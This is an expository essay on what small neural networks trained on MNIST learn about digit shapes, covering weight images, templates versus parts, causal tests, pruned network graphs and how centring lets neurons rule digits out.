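# What Small Neural Networks Learn About the Shapes of Handwritten Digits

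## Digit images, small classifiers and what counts as a part

Handwritten digit recognition is the task of naming the digit, from 0 to 9, in a small picture of someone's writing. Neural networks have done it well since the 1990s, and it is still a common first exercise for people learning to build them. Teachers often explain such a network by comparing it to how a person might describe a digit. A 9 is a loop on top of a line and an 8 is two loops, so presumably the network's early stages detect short edges, later stages join the edges into strokes and loops, and the last stage puts the digit together. Researchers can check this by looking inside a small network, and several groups have done so. Their answers differ, partly because their networks differ and partly because "the network detects strokes" can mean several things, and looking at a picture of the weights can settle only one of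 them.

### The images

Nearly all of this work uses MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale pictures of single digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. In their lecture slides *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky compare it to the fruit flies of genetics because both are quick to work with and already familiar. Each picture is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, stored as 784 numbers from 0 (blank background) to 255 (full ink), and has one of ten labels.

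The digits in MNIST (the M stands for "modified") come from two older collections of the US standards institute NIST, one written by Census Bureau employees and the other by high-school students. NIST had meant the employees' digits for training and the students' for testing, but the employees wrote much more cleanly. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, 1998) explains that conclusions should not depend on which digits are used for training and which for testing, so MNIST mixes both sources in both sets. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, later traced every image back to its NIST original. They found that 4,999 of the test images come from 48 Census employees and that these clean digits add little to a classifier's total error, so most errors on MNIST are on the students' digits.

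The preprocessing matters more for what follows. The makers of MNIST first scaled each black-and-white digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels without changing its proportions, and the smoothing in this step produced the grey levels. They then computed the digit's centre of mass, which is the average position of its ink, and shifted the digit until that point lay at the centre of the 28 by 28 field. As a result the position of any one stroke depends on all the others. A 7 with a heavy top bar has its centre of mass high up, so the whole digit ends up lower in the field than a 7 with a thin bar. (A network can exploit this, and at least one does.)

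Small classifiers learn about shape at particular places on the grid, so the way digits are centred affects their accuracy. LeCun, Cortes and Burges note in *The MNIST Database*, the page where they distribute the images, that some methods, "particularly template-based methods", make fewer errors when each digit is centred by its bounding box rather than its centre of mass. Yadav and Bottou found a rounding error in the original code that leaves the average centre of mass half a pixel away from the true centre. A classifier trained on correctly centred images does substantially worse on the standard test set.

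### A classifier without a hidden layer

The simplest classifier one might try on these images has no intermediate stage. For each class *k* it multiplies every pixel value xᵢ by a weight wₖᵢ, sums the 784 products and adds a constant bₖ, the bias:

sₖ = bₖ + Σᵢ wₖᵢ xᵢ

The score sₖ is called the *logit* of class *k*, and the classifier chooses the class with the largest logit. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), in *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, work through a toy example with four pixels of values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The class "cat" has weights 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and a bias of 1.1, so its score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8. The low score comes almost entirely from the second pixel, which is bright and has a negative weight. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all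 the scores. It keeps the scores in the same order, so it affects training and the stated confidence but not which digit is chosen.

Each class has one weight for each pixel, so one can draw its weights as a picture, placing each weight at its pixel's position and using one colour for positive weights and another for negative ones. This picture is the *weight image*. The entire digit classifier consists of ten weight images and ten biases, a total of 7,850 numbers. O'Reilly's *Not another MNIST tutorial with TensorFlow* compares the weight images to ten cheat sheets, of the kind a teacher lays over a multiple-choice exam to mark it.

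LeCun reported in 1998 that this model gets 12% of the test digits wrong, so ten fixed pictures are enough to classify the other 88%. Deslanting, which shears each digit until its main axis is upright, lowered the error to 8.4%, a reduction of nearly a third.

A weight image shows what separates a digit from its rivals, rather than what the digit looks like. This follows from a training rule in the slides of Hinton and colleagues. For each image, the rule raises the weights from the inked pixels to the correct class, then lowers the weights from the same pixels to whichever class the network guessed. When the guess is right, the two changes cancel. When the network mistakes a 7 for a 9, every inked pixel gains weight for 7 and loses it for 9, and the reverse happens when it mistakes a 9 for a 7. Over many such mistakes, the weights from the lower stem, which both digits share, go up and down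 about equally often, so weight builds up only where the digits differ. *Example of Learning*, a transcript of the spoken lecture, reports that the weight images for 7 and 9 have little of use below the halfway line and mainly register whether there is a loop or a horizontal bar at the top.

The model's weakness is that it has only one template for each digit. Hinton and colleagues describe it as using a rigid template for each shape and choosing the one that overlaps most with the ink. Johnson (2019) also describes one template per category in lecture slides. Some people close the top of a 4 and others leave it open, and some cross their 7s, so a single weight image has to match every way of writing a digit. Li and colleagues list a class with several separate clusters of examples among the hard cases for any linear classifier.

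### Adding a hidden layer

The standard remedy is to put a layer of *hidden neurons* between the pixels and the scores. Neuron *j* computes its own weighted sum of the pixels and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. For a rectified neuron this function replaces negative values with zero:

aⱼ = max(0, bⱼ + Σᵢ wⱼᵢ xᵢ)

(Older networks use the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the weighted sum; it rises smoothly from 0 to 1.) The number aⱼ is the neuron's *activation* on this particular image. The logits are now weighted sums of activations:

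sₖ = cₖ + Σⱼ vₖⱼ aⱼ

Every hidden neuron has 784 incoming weights, so it too has a weight image. It also has ten outgoing weights vₖⱼ, one for each digit.

LeCun found an error rate of 4.7% with 300 hidden neurons and 4.5% with 1,000. On deslanted digits, the error rate with 300 was 1.6%. By 2003, according to the table that LeCun and colleagues keep, a network with 800 hidden neurons and a different training objective had reached 1.6% without deslanting. These networks make far fewer errors than a classifier with only ten weight images, one per digit, but their weights are no longer readable, for several reasons.

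The meaning of a hidden neuron's weight image depends on the neuron's ten outgoing weights, so the weight image doesn't belong to any one digit. The neuron may raise the logits of 5 and 7, lower that of 6 and leave the rest unchanged. A pixel's contribution to a logit also depends on the other pixels. For a given input image, neurons with zero activation contribute nothing, so each logit is again a weighted sum of pixels, in which pixel *i* counts towards class *k* with weight Σⱼ vₖⱼ wⱼᵢ, summed over the active neurons. Each class therefore still has one weight image for that input, but the weight images change when a different input activates a different set of neurons. Three hundred neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ such sets in principle. The training images will produce only a tiny fraction of those, but still far too many to look at.

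Some of the speckle in a weight image is meaningless noise left over from the random values the weights had before training. The model without a hidden layer can start with all weights at zero, as it does in O'Reilly's tutorial, but programmers start hidden neurons at small random values because identical neurons would receive identical corrections and never come to differ. If a corner pixel is blank in every training image, its weight is always multiplied by zero. Training then never changes that weight (unless a separate penalty shrinks it), so the random starting value stays in the picture. scikit-learn's *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST*, part of the manual of a widely used software library, adds that weights without structure may belong to neurons the network hardly uses, and that very large weights may be a sign of a badly chosen training setup.

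Nothing in the training favours tidy shapes. 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network* points out that the procedure makes no use of which pixels are next to each other. The network would learn just as well if the 784 pixels were shuffled in the same way for every image. Any strokes that appear in the weights come from the digits in the images, not from a built-in bias towards lines.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal notes from the company's interpretability researchers, calls the analysis "relatively straightforward" for a network without a hidden layer, but says the neurons "appear inscrutable" once one is added. As of January 2024, the researchers knew of no account of the mechanism by which even very simple networks classify MNIST.

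### Templates and parts

Single neurons may be the wrong thing to look at, so a broader term is useful. A *feature* is a direction in pixel space or activation space that some method picks out as a unit of what the network represents. It may be one neuron or a fixed mixture of many, as in the superposition hypothesis discussed later. Two kinds of feature matter here.

A *template* matches one whole way of drawing one digit, such as an upright 4 with an open top, while a *part* matches a piece of a digit, like a stroke, curve or loop, and can apply to several digits.

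Learning either parts or several whole-digit templates would overcome the weakness of a single rigid template. Hinton and colleagues argue for parts, saying that handwriting varies too much for whole-shape matching and so one must learn the features a digit "is composed of". Anthropic's notes describe the other possibility, in which a network learns many templates for each digit, one for each way of drawing it.

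We can't tell these apart by accuracy, although people often write as if we could. LeCun's comparison includes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores all 60,000 training images whole and gives a new digit the label of the stored images closest to it. It contains no parts, and its error was 5.0%, about the same as that of the network with 300 hidden neurons. A second method in the comparison is even closer to using many templates. It had 1,000 units in ten groups of 100, each group fitted by clustering the images of a single digit, and a linear classifier on top. Its error was 3.6%, lower than that of either network with one hidden layer on the same images. Hinton and colleagues are right that one template per digit is too few, but this method did rather well with a hundred per digit.

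A hard case for these definitions is a hidden neuron with a weight of 1 on each of eight pixels in a short horizontal strip near the top of the grid, a weight of zero everywhere else and a bias of −5. Pixel values run from 0 for no ink to 1 for full ink. When the top bar of a 5 covers the strip, the weighted sum is 8, and the activation is 3 after the bias is added. Moving the bar up two rows reduces the activation to zero. Is this neuron a detector of horizontal bars, and so a part?

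A bar in only one place can count as a part, because the definition does not require parts to be independent of position. If it did, we would know without any experiment that small fully connected networks do not learn parts, since no neuron in such a network could detect a bar wherever it appeared. Each neuron's weights are tied to particular pixels, and 3Blue1Brown notes that training has no way to carry a pattern from one region of the grid to another. Convolutional networks were designed to avoid this limitation by applying the same small set of weights at every position.

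The answer depends on whether other digits use the neuron. A 7 whose bar lies on the same strip also gives an activation of 3. If the outgoing weights raise the logits of both 5 and 7, the neuron counts as a part, though a narrow one. If we then add negative weights along the diagonal where the stem of a 7 runs, the bright bar in the weight image looks the same, but the ink of the stem cancels that of the bar, and the neuron stays at zero on 7s. It now responds to a piece of a 5 and is used only for 5s, so it is a fragment of a 5 rather than a part or a template. If we add positive weights down the rest of the digit, the fragment at some point becomes a template. There is no sharp line between the two, and some published features fall awkwardly in between.

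### Three kinds of evidence

The two versions of the bar neuron behave differently, but their pictures look almost the same at a glance. What a feature resembles, when it is active, and whether the output depends on it are separate questions.

Drawing the weights as an image shows only whether they resemble a stroke. In the classifier without a hidden layer, the weight image for 7 concentrates on a horizontal bar at the top, which looks like a stroke, but this model cannot have parts because each weight image serves only one digit. A hidden neuron with a clear curve in its weight image may have a bias so negative that no digit ever activates it, or outgoing weights so close to zero that its activation barely affects the output. The image shows neither the bias nor the outgoing weights. People also readily see strokes in blobs, especially when they expect to find them.

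To learn when a feature is active, one runs the test images through the network and records the activations. For the bar neuron, one would check whether both 5s and 7s activate it, and whether it still responds when the rest of the digit changes. A popular shortcut is to look only at the images with the highest activations and ask what they have in common. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of methods for working out how networks compute their answers, gives good reasons to distrust this shortcut. Looking only at the top images often yields a plausible interpretation even for an arbitrarily chosen direction. The interpretation can also depend on the data. Human annotators gave the same directions in the language model BERT dramatically different meanings when the examples came from different datasets. On MNIST, the equivalent mistake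 would be to show the bar neuron only 5s and conclude that it detects 5s. All such evidence is also correlational, since a neuron may be active on every 5 without affecting the network's answer.

A *causal test* shows whether the output depends on the feature. One changes or removes the feature and checks whether the output changes as the interpretation predicts. With a single hidden layer, the effect is exact and easy to compute, because setting neuron *j* to zero lowers the logit of class *k* by vₖⱼaⱼ. If the bar neuron has an activation of 3 on some 5 and an outgoing weight of 0.8 to that class, removing it lowers the logit for 5 by 2.4. Its outgoing weight to 7 shows whether removing it would also lower the logit for 7. In deeper networks the effect also travels through later layers, so one has to rerun the network with the altered value. The predicted class may stay the same even when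 the logits change. If the 5 led its nearest rival by 4 and the rival's logit is unaffected, it still leads by 1.6. It is therefore better to report the shift in the logits along with the number of digits that change class.

One can instead alter the image, say by erasing the top bar of a 5, and measure how the activation changes. This tests what drives the feature, not how the feature affects the output, and Sharkey and colleagues recommend that a description cover both. They also warn that interventions can push a network outside the range of its training data, where it may behave oddly for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. In MNIST, for example, erasing the top bar of a 5 moves its centre of mass away from the centre of the grid, which creates an image that the preprocessing could never have produced. If the logits change, the cause could be the missing bar or the off-centre position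 of the remaining strokes.

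## A network with two layers of sixteen neurons, and the loops it did not learn

*Neural Networks*, a popular series of lessons from October 2017 by the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown, which also publishes its lessons as text, describes how a network might recognize digits from edges, strokes and loops, then checks this idea against a trained network. The opening lesson, *But what is a Neural Network?*, describes a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The hope is that each neuron in the first hidden layer responds to a small edge in one place, and each neuron in the second responds to a larger piece, such as a long line or a loop. The loop neuron would respond to any loopy pattern near the top of the image, not just one exact set of pixels.

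Michael Nielsen's online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* gives an older version of 3Blue1Brown's explanation, using a single hidden layer in which four neurons each detect a piece of a 0. Nielsen calls this a heuristic and says nothing forces the network to work that way. 3Blue1Brown is equally careful, and says it chose two hidden layers to suit its explanation and 16 neurons per layer because they fit on the screen.

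### 13,002 numbers and what training made of them

Every neuron has one weight for each neuron in the layer before it, plus a bias:

- first hidden layer: 784 × 16 + 16 = 12,560
- second hidden layer: 16 × 16 + 16 = 272
- output layer: 16 × 10 + 10 = 170

The total is 13,002, and almost 97% of these numbers sit between the pixels and the first hidden layer. 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn* explains how training sets them. All 13,002 start at random values, and many small steps then reduce a cost. For one image the cost is

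C = Σₖ (aₖ − yₖ)²

where aₖ is the output for digit *k*, a number between 0 and 1, and the target yₖ is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine.

The trained network classifies about 96% of new images correctly, and some changes to the hidden layers raise this to about 98%. But the weights of the first hidden layer do not show edges. 3Blue1Brown describes images of these weights as almost random, with some loose blobs.

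The first layer's weight images are good evidence against tidy edge detectors, but weaker evidence against loop detectors. A neuron in the second hidden layer has 16 incoming weights, which connect it to first-layer neurons rather than pixels, so it has no weight image to inspect. It might still respond mainly to digits with a loop at the top by combining blobs. Testing this would require recording its activation on many 0s, 6s, 8s and 9s, and the lesson reports no such measurements. It does suggest that readers draw a 3 in the online demo, slowly extend it to an 8, and watch which neurons change as the network's answer switches.

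The opening lesson also proposes a thought experiment in which all the weights are set by hand. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), a preliminary note from a three-day project, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues had OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra do this for a slightly larger network, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Astra saw no images and wrote all the weights in one reply. It designed the first hidden layer to detect strokes, bars, patches of ink and the interiors of loops, and the second to compare these with several variants of each digit. Three such networks averaged 49.6% accuracy on the test images, compared with 96.7% for the same architecture after training. They did worst on 9s, the textbook case of a loop on a line, and recognised only 17 to 23% of them. Stroke and loop detectors therefore fit into a network of about this size, but a rough set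 of them performs much worse than what training finds. A designer who could look at the data and adjust the weights would presumably do better.

### A confident answer to noise

3Blue1Brown then gives the trained network an image of random pixels. The network classifies it as a 5, with as much confidence as it does a real 5. Its ten outputs are separate sigmoid neurons, so they could all have stayed near zero.

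The lesson attributes this mostly to training the network only on clear, centred digits, with a cost function that never favoured uncertain outputs. The claim about the cost function is a little too strong. Suppose a scrawl is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9. If the network outputs 1 for 4 and 0 for every other digit, the cost is 0 when the digit is a 4 and 2 when it is a 9, for an average of 1. If it outputs 0.5 for both 4 and 9 and 0 for the rest, the cost is always 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the cost function does favour uncertainty between two digits. But no training image has a target of ten zeros, so nothing in training favours uncertainty about whether the image contains a digit at all.

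*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) tests this explanation on a more accurate MNIST network. After ordinary training, the network's confidence in its top choice averaged 0.991 on real digits and 0.463 on noise. Adding noise images to the training, and rewarding equal confidence in all ten digits for them, lowered confidence on noise to 0.100, an even split, while raising the test error only from 0.51% to 0.74%. So the missing incentive matters, but the figure of 0.463 also suggests that noise does not always produce an answer as confident as the lesson's 5. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) finds that predictions often drift towards a fixed, cautious value as inputs move away from the training data.

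Pixels that are blank in every training image keep their random starting weights, which may contribute too. A noise image has ink on those pixels, so the weights add an arbitrary amount to the input of every neuron in the first hidden layer.

None of this shows whether the network uses parts. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) tested a convolutional MNIST network with a 0.94% error rate. They repeatedly mutated images and kept those that scored highest for each digit. In fewer than 50 rounds, this produced images that looked nothing like digits but that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. When they used a method that favours regular patterns, the images for 1 tended to contain vertical bars and those for 2 a horizontal bar in the lower half. A network can apparently respond to something like a stroke and still classify images that don't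 look like digits with high confidence.

The lesson's point about neighbouring pixels bears more directly on edges. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) proved a stronger version of it in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*. A rotation of the 784-dimensional space can replace each pixel with a mixture of all the pixels. Applying any such rotation to both the training and test images does not change the distribution of the network's predictions, provided it is trained with plain gradient descent from normally distributed starting weights. An edge is a compact group of neighbouring pixels, and this kind of training gives such a group no advantage over a scattered one.

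### Why one neuron makes a poor loop detector

The opening lesson shows how to build an edge detector by hand. One puts positive weights along a short strip and negative weights above and below it, so that a solid blob of ink doesn't score as highly as a thin line. The same recipe gives a ring detector on a grid of 5 by 5 cells, with a weight of +1 on the eight cells around the centre, −4 on the centre and 0 elsewhere:

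```
 0   0   0   0   0
 0  +1  +1  +1   0
 0  +1  −4  +1   0
 0  +1  +1  +1   0
 0   0   0   0   0
```

If an inked cell counts as 1 and a blank cell as 0, the weighted sums are as follows.

| Drawing | Weighted sum |
|---|---|
| Ring of eight cells around the centre | 8 |
| The same ring with one cell missing | 7 |
| Two vertical bars, left and right of the centre | 6 |
| Filled block of 3 by 3 cells | 8 − 4 = 4 |
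| Complete ring, moved one cell sideways | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| Complete ring, moved one cell diagonally | 2 − 4 = −2 |
| Large ring along the border of the grid | 0 |

The negative centre lowers the filled block's score, as intended. But a perfect ring shifted one cell to the side scores 0, because its edge now lies on the −4, while two bars that form no loop score 6.

A bias can't fix this. With a bias of −5 and a rectified neuron, the activation is 3 for the centred ring, 2 for the broken ring, 1 for the two bars and 0 for the shifted ring. A bias of −7.5 excludes everything in the table except the centred ring, but it also excludes that ring in slightly lighter ink, since eight cells at 0.9 add up to only 7.2. The weighted sum measures how much ink lies in the right places, not whether a line closes on itself. Each missing cell lowers the sum by one, whether or not it opens the loop.

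A second layer can help detect a loop in different positions. The small ring fits into the 5 by 5 grid in nine places, so nine ring neurons and one neuron that adds up their activations would detect it in any of them. On the MNIST grid the same ring has 26 × 26 = 676 possible places, and real loops also vary in size and slant. The lesson's network has 16 neurons to cover all of this. (Convolutional networks avoid learning a separate copy of the ring neuron for each place.) Centring the digits helps, since the loop of a 9 is usually in the upper half, but its exact position still varies by more than a cell. A neuron needs smeared weights to detect the loop despite this variation, so blobs may be a sensible solution for a network this small.

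### Ten neurons, and six

Smaller networks should be easier to interpret. In a Northwestern University poster, *Behavior Analysis of Simple MNIST Neural Net*, Soucy trained a network with one hidden layer of ten neurons, which classified 90.92% of the test images correctly. Soucy also matched each test image to the digit whose average training image it most resembled, which was correct 82.08% of the time. Soucy concludes that the network captures subtler variation than the average shapes do.

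That may be so, but the gap is not evidence that the network learned to detect parts of digits. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) reports 92.50% for a classifier with no hidden layer in which to represent parts. Soucy's network, with ten hidden neurons, scored slightly lower.

Soucy also rebuilt the test images from their principal components, the patterns along which the images differ most, ordered by how much of the variation each accounts for. Adding all the components in the right proportions reproduces any image. When Soucy used only the 40 or so largest, the network still reached about 90% accuracy, close to its full accuracy. This result comes from changing the images rather than judging by eye, and it is some evidence against sharp edge detectors, because the largest components are broad and smooth.

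The poster's comparison with individual neurons is weaker. Soucy assigned each component to the digit whose average image contained the most of it, then averaged the components assigned to each digit. The results looked much like the weight images of the hidden neurons. One neuron (labeled 10 in one place on the poster and 9 in another) also had a mix of components similar to that of the average 9, which would make it something like a template. No other neuron matched a digit in this way, and one match among the hundred possible pairs of ten neurons and ten digits could be a coincidence. Soucy allows that it may be an accident of that training run, since the shapes change whenever the network is retrained from new random weights.

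There is also a mathematical reason to expect such resemblances. Gradient descent changes the weights of a first-layer neuron by adding or subtracting multiples of the training images. Unless a separate penalty interferes, the final weight image of neuron *j* is therefore

wⱼ = wⱼ(start) + Σₙ cⱼₙ xₙ

where xₙ is training image *n* and cⱼₙ is the total multiple of it that training has added. The learned part is a blend of digits, whatever the neuron detects, and the components that dominate the digits will usually dominate the blend as well.

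Averaging the images that activate a neuron has a similar bias. *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (2026) still uses this method to interpret an MNIST network with hidden layers of 64 and 16 neurons. Every image averaged is a whole digit, so even the average for a neuron that detects only a top bar would look like a blurred 5 laid over a 7. Width may matter too. *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019) compared MNIST networks with 20 and 2,048 hidden neurons and found that single neurons in the narrow network responded to images that looked more like digits, although both networks reached 99.0% accuracy.

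Only one study here reports bars, and it used printed letters instead of handwriting. In *Letters of the Alphabet*, Beyenne (2022) trained a network with six hidden nodes on the 26 capital letters, each drawn once in black and white on a 9-by-9 grid. Beyenne drew the weights as heatmaps, listed the letters that activated each node, and described most nodes as combinations of bars. For instance, node 1 has a vertical bar on the left and horizontal bars at the top and middle, and responds most strongly to P, F and E.

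Parts should be easier to learn when shapes are uniform. Printed letters that fill the grid have their left bars in the same column, so one strip of positive weights could detect the bar in P, F, E, R and B, whereas handwritten stems vary in slant and position. In a second experiment, on groups of similar letters, Beyenne also added 10% noise and found that it did not help the nodes generalise. But this noise doesn't move the bars, so it doesn't imitate the variation in handwriting.

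The same uniformity makes the heatmaps hard to trust. If the training images consist of bars, a blend of them will show bars too. Laying P, F and E on top of each other gives a bright left column and bright rows at the top and middle, which is nearly Beyenne's description of node 1. The heatmap would look the same whether the node detects shared bars or blends three whole letters. The fact that each node responds to several letters doesn't show which it is, since six nodes could hardly tell 26 letters apart otherwise. A better test would be to measure node 1's response to the left bar alone and the top bar alone, then switch the node off and see which letters the network gets wrong.

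## A pruned network that can be drawn in full

A weight image shows one neuron's connections to the pixels, but not how the network uses that neuron's output. In 2020 Böhm and colleagues removed as many weights as they could from an MNIST network and tried to draw its whole calculation.

The network has two hidden layers of 32 rectified neurons, with 26,432 weights and 74 biases. All but 1,344 of the weights connect the pixels to the first hidden layer. After three passes through the training images, the network classified over 95% of the test digits correctly. A diagram with a line for every weight would be unreadable, so the first step was to remove most of the weights.

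### Lottery-ticket pruning

Removing weights from a trained network is called *pruning*. Böhm and colleagues used a pruning method from *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018).

1. Give the network random starting weights and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Set the weights that are now closest to zero to exactly zero, permanently.
4. Put every surviving weight back to its starting value from step 1.
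5. Train the surviving weights again.

A network can be pruned once or in many rounds. If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, about half are left after three rounds and about 2% after 17 or 18. Frankle and Carbin prefer many rounds because, although this takes more training, it produces smaller networks that still work.

Step 4 is unusual because the obvious choice would be to keep the trained values. It is based on the hypothesis that a large random network contains a small network whose starting values happen to suit training. Frankle and Carbin call this small network a winning ticket. They tested the idea on an MNIST network with 266,000 weights in layers of 300, 100 and 10 neurons. It learned fastest with 21% of its weights left, and was still as accurate as the original with 3.6%. When they kept the same connections but drew new random starting values, accuracy was already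 falling at 21%. The choice of connections alone therefore can't explain the result.

Böhm and colleagues pruned much more heavily than this. They removed only weights, not biases, and kept 539 weights, or 2% of the original number. The network still classified 90.5% of the test digits correctly. Even if all 539 weights were in the first layer, each of its 32 neurons would be connected to fewer than 17 of the 784 pixels on average.

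The network now makes about twice as many errors as before. It is slightly less accurate than the classifier without a hidden layer in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (92.5%), but it uses 613 numbers instead of 7,850. Its accuracy doesn't imply that it detects strokes or loops.

### The computation as a graph

In the drawing, every pixel, multiplication, addition and nonlinearity is a node, and lines carry the results from one node to the next. For example, the graph of a neuron that reads two pixels, x and y, and computes max(0, 2x − 3y + 1) has a node for each pixel, one for each multiplication, one for the sum and one for the maximum. The drawing can also show the range of possible values at each node. If x and y lie between 0 and 1, the sum lies between −2 and 3, and the output between 0 and 3. A weight of zero contributes nothing, so leaving out its line doesn't change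 the calculation.

For the network with 539 weights, this gave 963 nodes and 1,173 lines, which Böhm and colleagues still found too dense to learn much from. To simplify it, they replaced the first layer's multiplications with weight images and drew a separate graph for each digit's score, showing only the nodes that feed into it. The separate graphs are easier to read, but they hide which intermediate results several digits share. That is unfortunate here, because sharing between digits distinguishes a part from a fragment of one digit.

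Some of the weight images showed recognisable shapes, while others looked like randomly scattered pixels. The calculation after the first layer was still hard to follow, so Böhm and colleagues ran six test digits through the network and drew each connection with a thickness proportional to the value it carried. This let them trace individual decisions. For example, the score for 0 depends on a neuron that responds to ink in the middle of the image. The stem of a 1 activates this neuron, which is the main reason the network doesn't classify the 1 as a 0. A 6 activates some of the neurons that favour 0, but the effect of the ink in the middle outweighs theirs.

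This is better evidence than a weight image alone because the graph contains the entire calculation, so we can calculate exactly how much the centre neuron contributes to the score for each image. But six images can't show how often the network relies on that neuron.

Böhm and colleagues then noticed that a weight image with 784 weights is no harder to look at than one with 17, so pruning the first layer gains little. They pruned only the later layers instead. This network kept about 95% of its original weights and reached 93.5% accuracy, while the later layers shrank to a fraction of their previous size. All the steps from the first layer to a digit's score now fitted into one clear diagram, but the weight images themselves became harder to interpret. They concluded that the number of weights is a poor measure of how readable a network is. One reader objected that the result resembles a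 decision tree placed on top of 32 learned filters, and that anyone who wants a decision tree could train one directly.

The score for 2 in this network is −2.39 for every image. Presumably pruning cut every path from the pixels to that score and left only constants. The network can still recognise 2s. It chooses the digit with the highest score, so it defaults to 2 when the other nine scores are all below −2.39.

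Nine variable scores are enough to distinguish ten digits, because only the differences between scores matter. Adding the same number to all ten scores changes neither the chosen digit nor the softmax probabilities. Any digit could have the fixed score, and 2 may have ended up with it by accident in this training run.

### Ruling digits out

A reader who commented on the experiment proposed a more general explanation of the drawings, that the network mostly identifies a digit by ruling out the others. The commenter described two of the first-layer neurons as "not-a-0" detectors because they respond to ink in the centre, near the corners and at the extreme edges, where a 0 has none. Two more looked like "not-a-9" detectors, though they also affect the scores for 0 and 4, and another three looked like "not-a-4" detectors.

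With rectified neurons, a "not-a-4" detector differs from a 4 detector with its sign reversed. Let z measure how well the ink fits a 4, with negative values when ink lies where a 4 should be blank.

| Fit to a 4 (z) | 4 detector, max(0, z) | "Not-a-4" detector, max(0, −z) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (a very good 4) | 5 | 0 |
| 1 (a passable 4) | 1 | 0 |
| −1 (a little misplaced ink) | 0 | 1 |
| −10 (a lot of misplaced ink) | 0 | 10 |

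A 4 detector distinguishes good 4s from passable ones but treats all other images alike, whereas a "not-a-4" detector separates the other images by how little they resemble a 4 and treats all 4s alike. If the second detector's outgoing weight to the score for 4 is negative, misplaced ink lowers that score. A network built entirely from such neurons would choose the digit whose score was lowered least. The constant score for 2 fits this well, since the network can recognise a 2 only when the scores for all other digits fall below that constant.

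*Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* gives a small example of the same strategy and some evidence from a larger digit network. In this paper, Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla record which neurons are on and off for each input as a string of ones and zeros, which they call a neural code. Their first example is a hand-built network that detects when exactly one of two inputs is on. One hidden neuron switches on if at least one input is on, and the other switches on only if both are. Exactly one input is on when the first neuron is on and the second is off, so the second neuron serves only to rule out the case where both inputs are on.

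The paper then examines the weights from the last 16 hidden neurons to the ten digit scores in an unpruned MNIST network. The score for 6 has some of the strongest negative weights, from neurons 1, 4 and 5, and positive weights from neurons 2 and 3. Neurons 2 and 3 also count against 9, while neuron 1 counts in its favour. Neuron 3 also strongly supports 3. A single neuron can therefore count for some digits and against others. This gives some support to the idea that ruling out digits is one of the network's strategies, but not to the stronger claim that a network relies mostly on it. A large weight also matters little if the neuron is rarely active, and the paper does not test what happens when neurons are switched off.

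The paper claims more broadly that the neural code determines the network's answer. This is true only if images with the same code always get the same answer. Rectified neurons do not guarantee this, because a change in the ink can alter which score is highest without switching any neuron on or off.

### How far the ink reaches from the centre

The commenter's more surprising suggestion is about how the network tells a 7 from a 1. Two neurons that count against 1 responded strongly to the bottom tip of a 7, even though a 1 also has ink near the bottom of the image.

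The commenter's answer is MNIST's centring by centre of mass, which shifts a top-heavy 7 down and brings its tip closer to the edge. A simplified 1 and 7 show how large the effect can be. Suppose both have a stem 20 rows high and 2 pixels wide, which is 40 pixels of ink with an average row of 10.5. The 7 also has a bar that adds 20 pixels in its top two rows, with an average row of 1.5. The average row of the whole 7 is then

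(40 × 10.5 + 20 × 1.5) / 60 = 7.5

The centre of the grid lies at row 14.5, so the 1 moves down by 4 rows and fills rows 5 to 24, while the 7 moves down by 7 rows and fills rows 8 to 27. Ink in rows 25 to 27 rules out this 1, and ink in rows 5 to 7 rules out this 7. Another reader of the experiment noticed that the weights for 7 seemed to require the top few rows to be blank, which fits the result for the 7 here. The commenter agreed, and treated the 7 as an exception to the pattern of ruling digits out, because one neuron favours 7 when the top and the lower right corner of the image are empty.

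The same reasoning applies horizontally to 2 and 3. In the drawings, a "not-a-3" neuron responded to the right-hand end of a 2's tail. A 3 has most of its ink on the right, so centring moves it to the left. Suppose a 3 is 12 columns wide, with 40 pixels of ink at an average column of 10.5 and 20 pixels at an average of 4.5. Its centre of mass is at column 8.5, and centring puts it in columns 7 to 18. A 2 of the same width with evenly balanced ink ends up in columns 9 to 20, so its tail extends two columns further right than the 3.

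The commenter goes too far in saying a 3 could never have ink there, because MNIST doesn't fix the width of a digit. A 3 about 19 columns wide would reach as far right as that 2. But the margins in real images do vary in the way the argument depends on. *No Routing Needed Between Capsules* (2020) describes a training digit that could be moved 8 pixels left but only 4 right, and 5 up but only 3 down, without any ink leaving the grid.

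If this account is right, these neurons detect neither parts nor templates. A neuron that adds up the ink in the bottom rows responds to the tip of a 7, but it would respond equally to a stray dot or a short dash in the same place. The commenter points out that such a network need not detect whether lines are straight or curved, or whether they join properly.

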